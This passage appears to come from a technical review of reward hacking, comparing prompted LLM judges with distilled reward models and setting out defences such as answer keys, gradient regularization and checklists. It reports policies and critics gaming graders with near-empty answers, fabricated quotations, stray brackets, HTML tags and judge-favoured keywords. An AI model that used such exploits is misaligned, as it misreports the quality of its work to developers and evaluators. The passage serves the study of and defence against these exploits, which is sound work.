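A critic can mislead the judge, as a policy can. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques became much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which stopped the critic from dominating but left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think the critic will probably hack the judge in debate training unless developers restrict the players.

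Even with the limit, the critic did not learn to review honestly. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Against the standard judge, it pointed out steps the solution had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it often made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which a critic learned to win with spurious objections.

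Other changes to the procedure were less successful. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster. Making the policy write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell rapidly after the peak. Critics that were not trained alongside the policy worked no better than having no critic.

A distilled reward model can't readily use a critic. If it was trained only on answers, a critique would be unfamiliar text. Developers could train it on answers and critiques together, but both change as the policy trains, so the training data would probably become outdated even faster.

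Removing the question from a judge's prompt can make the judge harder to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that leaving only the answer and the answer key cut the prompted Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of near-empty answers on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. On a set of general reasoning questions, where the judge may need the question to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

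### An answer key for a few prompts

Developers who have only a few trusted answers can still use them to protect a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward, a method they call RLME. The reward was the log probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The model received no training as a grader, but it judged with its current weights, so the judge changed along with the policy.

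Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy generated text that repeated its final answer excessively or called that answer the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen and from other families, did not prevent the collapse.

Showing the judge the correct answer on some prompts did prevent it. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had the answers to 10% of prompts, and declined slightly when it had only 1%.

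The logarithm may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose that, without the key, the judge gives a correct solution a 0.90 probability of being right and an exploiting wrong one 0.99. The exploit's reward is then higher by ln(0.99 / 0.90), or about 0.1. With the key, the judge might give the wrong solution a probability of 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2, while the correct solution's reward is nearly 0. If one prompt in a hundred has a key, the loss of 9.2 on that prompt roughly cancels the gain of 0.1 on each of the other ninety-nine.

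A grader that can only give 0 or 1 cannot impose such a severe penalty, and in that case a few trusted answers may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty arithmetic checker with a correct one. Where accuracy would have plateaued, using the correct checker every ten steps only delayed its improvement, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the text that triggered the error.

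Trusted answers can help with a distilled reward model too. Developers could use them to set the reward directly on the prompts they cover, or add them to the reward model's training data. But including the answers in the input would not help a reward model that has not learned to use them.

### Restraining the policy

Developers who can't fix the grader can try to keep the policy away from its errors. A KL penalty is the usual way, although it made little difference against the distilled grader that Liu and colleagues tested it on. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restraint. They argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the training reward, where a small change in the policy would lose much of the score. Gradient regularization steers training toward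 flatter regions by maximising

J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

Here φ stands for the policy's weights, J for its average training reward, and ∇J for the gradient of that reward, which is large where the reward changes steeply. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. In one set-up, the method lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the outputs takes 7.4 seconds.

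Ackermann and colleagues tested both restraints on GSM8K with a prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the policies' accuracy, along with results from a rule-based check used in place of the judge.

| Restraint | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
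| None | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without restraint, the larger policy lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. Policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags. The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing but hardly helped the smaller one, while gradient regularization helped both considerably. Still, the policies trained with the judge ended up 15 and 8 points below those trained with the rule and the same restraint. Only the results for the smaller policy are averages of several runs.

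In the unrestrained runs, the size of the gradient rose when hacking began. Developers can measure it without an answer key, so it could serve as a warning.

Gradient regularization also helped with distilled reward models. Ackermann and colleagues fitted reward models to GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences on general instructions and measured how often each policy's answers beat reference answers. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons when trained without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The order was the same for smaller policies. GPT-4.1-Nano also judged the comparisons, so exploits that fool it wouldn't show up in these win rates.

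Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, although they did not observe this. A judge that accepts fluent wrong solutions may have such regions, because rewording a plausible solution often leaves it plausible. Judges without an answer key, like those in Wang's experiments, would therefore be a harder test of the method.

### Which grader is easier to repair?

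Distilled reward models are easier to repair than prompted judges when distillation introduced the error. The labelling model still grades the affected outputs correctly, so developers can retrain the reward model on its labels for new outputs, and repeat this as the policy changes. But if the reward model copied the error from the labelling model, developers have to repair the labelling model first. Because that model is itself a prompted judge, this is the same repair they would need if it supplied the reward directly.

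A critic or a few trusted answers could help repair a distilled reward model. For example, a judge that reads critiques could label the policy's latest outputs, and developers could then refit the reward model, which takes less compute to run, to those labels. The reward model would benefit from the critic without reading critiques during training. None of these experiments tried this combination, and the labels would still contain any errors the critiques had led the judge to make.

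The experiments also don't show which kind of grader gains more from the same repair. Ackermann and colleagues applied one method to both kinds, but on different tasks and with different measures of success. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

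## Does a judge's better generalisation make up for its weaknesses?

Prompted judges are more accurate than reward models on text very unlike the reward models' training data, but this advantage tends to disappear when the difference is milder. If general training made judges much more accurate in both cases, developers might reasonably accept their tendency to reward empty answers and invented rules. However, accuracy on unfamiliar text doesn't make a grader hard to fool.

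### Direct scores against distilled scores

The closest comparison is still Lee and colleagues' (2024), between a prompted PaLM 2 XS judge and a reward model distilled from it. Human annotators preferred summaries from the policy trained against the prompted judge to the starting policy's 74% of the time, and summaries from the policy trained against the reward model 68% of the time. Head to head, the prompted judge's policy won 60% of comparisons. Length explains some of these wins, and adjusting for it lowers the figures to 65%, 59% and 56%.

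The researchers suspected staleness but did not measure it. They tested the reward model only on a fixed set of human preferences. To measure staleness, they could have saved the policy at several points in training, had people compare pairs of outputs from each saved version, and checked whether the reward model's agreement with people declined.

Their procedure would also have hidden much of any exploitation. They picked four high-scoring checkpoints from each run and had a language model compare the outputs with the starting policy's. They then read about a dozen examples and kept the best checkpoint. The trained policies often added surplus full stops or spaces to the end of a summary, possibly because of reward hacking, and the researchers deleted these before people saw the summaries. The 60% therefore comes from comparing the best version of each policy, with the surplus characters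 removed.

### How accurate are judges on unfamiliar text?

Mahan, Phung and colleagues measured generalisation directly in *Generative Reward Models* (2024). They built all their graders from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one experiment, they trained the graders on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, programming and logic problems. They then tested them on held-out pairs from the same set and on RewardBench, a public test that also covers chat and safety. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each grader chose the better answer.

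| Grader | UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, reasons first | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Trained, reasons first | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |
| Trained, answers directly | About 94 | 70.8 | Below 78.0 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | About 94 | Below 50 | Below 78.0 |

The reward model was among the best graders on familiar problems, but on new reasoning problems it scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that it had learned to favour some feature that went with correct answers in UltraInteract and with wrong ones in RewardBench. The prompted judge was much less accurate on UltraInteract, but its accuracy hardly varied between subjects.

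The prompted judge had no such advantage when the training data were broader. Mahan and colleagues also trained graders on UltraFeedback, which contains 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. On RewardBench, the trained grader that answered directly scored 78.9%, the one that reasoned first scored 81.9%, and the prompted judge scored 77.8%.

A year later, in *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the VerifyRM team) found that the prompted judge did worse on unfamiliar text too. They used the same Llama model and trained their graders on about 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a varied set of human preferences. HelpSteer3 is somewhat harder and comes from similar sources. RewardBench and RM-Bench differ more from the training data, and RM-Bench tests whether a grader notices small errors and ignores style.

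| Test | Prompted | Bradley-Terry | Trained, short reasoning | Trained, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 67.5 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 81.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.3 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| RewardBench | 71.0 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 63.8 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 75.1 |

On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, the prompted judge chose correctly only 45.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the Bradley-Terry model.

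The breadth of the training data probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. A reward model trained only on reasoning problems grades other text poorly, while one trained on a few thousand varied conversations does fairly well. Mahan and colleagues also took a majority vote over 32 verdicts from each generative grader, which raises accuracy by a few points. During reinforcement learning, the prompts usually stay the same and only how the policy answers changes. This shift is closer to the milder ones in these tests, at least early in training, so a prompted judge may not be the more accurate grader.

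Training a model to reason before its verdict gave more consistent gains than using it untrained, but the source of the reasoning mattered. Mahan and colleagues trained one grader on explanations written by a model that already knew the right verdict. This grader matched their best reasoning grader on familiar data but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect the explanations were too different from what the grader would have written itself.

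The reward models in both studies were trained on labels that came with the datasets, not distilled from the prompted judge. Mahan and colleagues trained no policies and left reward hacking to future work. Hong, Yu and colleagues trained policies on 3,000 prompts and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with reference answers. After an adjustment for length, the policy trained against the Bradley-Terry model won 27.5% of comparisons, up from 24.5% before training. The policies trained against graders that reasoned won about 32%, whether the reasoning was short or long. Without the adjustment, the policy trained against one of the long-reasoning graders won 47.2%, compared with about 41% for short reasoning, but its answers had become 24% longer than the starting policy's. The grader's large gain in accuracy seems to have led mostly to longer answers. The researchers did not track a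 gold measure during training, so the results don't show when any of these graders began to fail.

### A less accurate judge that trained better policies

A grader can do worse on a static test and still provide a better reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports this for a prompted Qwen2.5-72B judge. The researchers first had the model write a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each instruction. The judge then scored every answer from 0 to 100 on each requirement, and the researchers averaged 25 samples of each score. If a small program could check a requirement, such as the use of a particular word, they also averaged in its result.

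On RewardBench's reasoning questions, this judge was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and 97.3% for ArmoRM-8B, two reward models from other teams. On safety, the gap was around 20 points. The researchers then used each grader to choose between pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained that model on the choices with direct preference optimization.

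| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Prompted judge | Prompted judge with checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The judge with checklists trained the best policy on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Skywork did better on the other two, which test general conversation.

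The fourth column of scores shows that training with the same 72-billion-parameter judge, asked for one overall score without a checklist, made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. So the improvement came from the checklists, and the judge's general training was not enough by itself. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave full marks to a Spanish translation full of stray symbols and words from other languages. Skywork, a far smaller reward model, handled this strange text better, giving it 0 compared with 25.5 for a correct translation.

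The policy had little chance to exploit any of these graders, because it wrote two answers to each prompt before training began, the grader chose between them, and the policy wrote no new answers during training. Even so, in early experiments policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. The study is good evidence that accuracy on RewardBench is a poor guide to a grader's usefulness over a short stretch of training, but it doesn't show what would happen over a long one.

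### Unfamiliar text and text selected to fool the grader

All of these accuracy figures come from text written to do the task, not to please the particular grader. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever text the grader scores highly, so a grader that is accurate on the first kind of text can still be exploited when text is selected for its scores.

Suppose grader A misjudges 1% of outputs, all of them poor outputs that it scores above every good one. Grader B misjudges 10% of outputs, all of them good ones that it scores too low. Grader A is much more accurate. But if an algorithm draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a poor output 63% of the time with grader A (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With grader B it almost never will, because grader B nearly always scores some good output correctly. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection at every step and makes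 the selected outputs more common, so the share of outputs that grader A misjudges grows during training.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such a case, in which an optimiser repeatedly revised an AI agent to raise a judge's score and the agent ended up imitating the vocabulary that the judge rewarded. Nothing had directed the optimiser to the judge's sensitivity to keywords, but copying the right words was an easier way to gain points than doing more precise work. The researchers had also spent four rounds improving the prompt of a judge of code quality, adding stricter definitions, caps on the score for known defects and instructions to verify its reasoning. None of these rounds got past a ceiling in the judge's agreement with experts. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement by 9.3 points, to 51.9%. This made the judge more accurate on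 ordinary code, but it may not make the keywords any less effective.

Earlier examples fit the distinction. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the untrained one on ordinary answers but easier to fool. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between training and validation reward with a judge than with an answer key. That gap measures how well the policy's gains carry over to new problems, and gains from a trick that works on every problem would carry over fully.

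Honest text can also be harder to grade, even when it has not been selected for high scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, although neither model had learned to fool it. The study did not involve reinforcement learning. If prompted judges behave similarly during training, their accuracy will fall as the policy improves, much as a stale reward model's does.

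### How the length of training changes the choice

A judge that starts out as the better grader may become the worse one over a long enough optimization run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula that makes this trade-off easier to think about. The result comes from GPT-3-era models at OpenAI, but later work still builds on it.

A 6-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human annotators and also served as the gold measure. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. These smaller models were therefore distilled, but from another reward model rather than a prompted judge. The researchers then used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, without a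 KL penalty.

In every run, the gold measure rose and then fell, and its gain over the starting policy closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly further training erodes the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d. Quality returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak.

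Larger reward models had nearly the same α but a smaller β, and a modest reduction in β moves the peak to a much larger KL distance. With α at 0.9, for example, reducing β from 0.45 to 0.30 moves the peak from 7 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.2 to 2.2. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, but beyond that more data helped. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL distance.

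If a hypothetical judge had α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, and a hypothetical reward model had α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, training against the judge would bring faster progress at first, but that progress would fade sooner.

| d | KL distance (nats) | Gain with the judge | Gain with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.71 | 1.38 |
| 4.1 | 16 | 2.03 (peak) | 1.95 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 | 2.22 (peak) |
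| 11.0 | 122 | 0 | 1.98 |

The curves cross where 1.2 − 0.5 ln d equals 0.9 − 0.3 ln d, at d = 4.5, a KL distance of about 20 nats. The judge is the better choice before that point and the reward model after it. In runs without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly linearly. If the curves crossed at step 300, the policy trained on the judge would peak around step 270 and the one trained on the reward model around step 495.

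Swapping the two graders' coefficients reverses the result, putting the reward model ahead until 20 nats and the judge ahead afterwards, which is the order the staleness argument predicts. A judge with the higher α and the lower β would be ahead at almost every distance. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to reward models' failures on text outside their training data, so a judge that generalised better should have a lower β, unless its exploitable errors raised β again. Weak judges, such as the prompted 4-billion-parameter one that Liu and colleagues tried, may also have a low α.

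Retraining shifts the comparison in the reward model's favour. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds β · d · ln k to the gain. Two rounds would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs, and four would quadruple them. But their calculation assumes that every round works as well as the first, and Wolf and colleagues saw the gains become small after three rounds.

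### Has anyone fitted the curve to a prompted judge?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a fit, so there are no measured values of α and β to replace the invented ones. Raychev and colleagues come closest, using language models as graders. They fitted their curves after the experiments and could not independently confirm which training step each recorded KL distance belonged to, so they draw no quantitative conclusion about how quality depends on that distance.

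*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to policies trained directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. GPT-4 compared the outputs only as the gold measure, so the study did not test its weaknesses as a source of reward. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve matters less than the fact that it rises and then falls.

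More recent work concerns how much data a reward model needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL distance the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, 50,000 comparisons support a useful KL distance of about 7 nats, and 50 million support about 14. A thousand times as much data thus doubles the useful distance but raises the highest possible gain by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure and distilled reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the results closely matched the predicted pattern. These experiments selected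 the best of several outputs or reweighted a fixed set, and did not use reinforcement learning.

This limit may favour prompted judges, which don't depend on a set of comparisons, but the theory can't show how large their advantage is. Aouad and colleagues assume that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the data, whereas real reward models are built on language models and generalise to some extent.

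A prompted judge may also fail suddenly rather than along a smooth curve. For example, a policy might learn to begin every answer with a phrase it used to open only one answer in a thousand. That moves the policy only 6.9 nats, or d = 2.6, where the invented judge's curve is still rising and shows a gain of 1.9. But if the judge accepts any answer that begins with the phrase, the policy no longer needs to solve the task, and real quality can collapse well before the predicted peak. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warn that such behaviour could break the trends they found. A developer who fitted α and β to the first part of a run against a prompted judge would have no warning of such a collapse.
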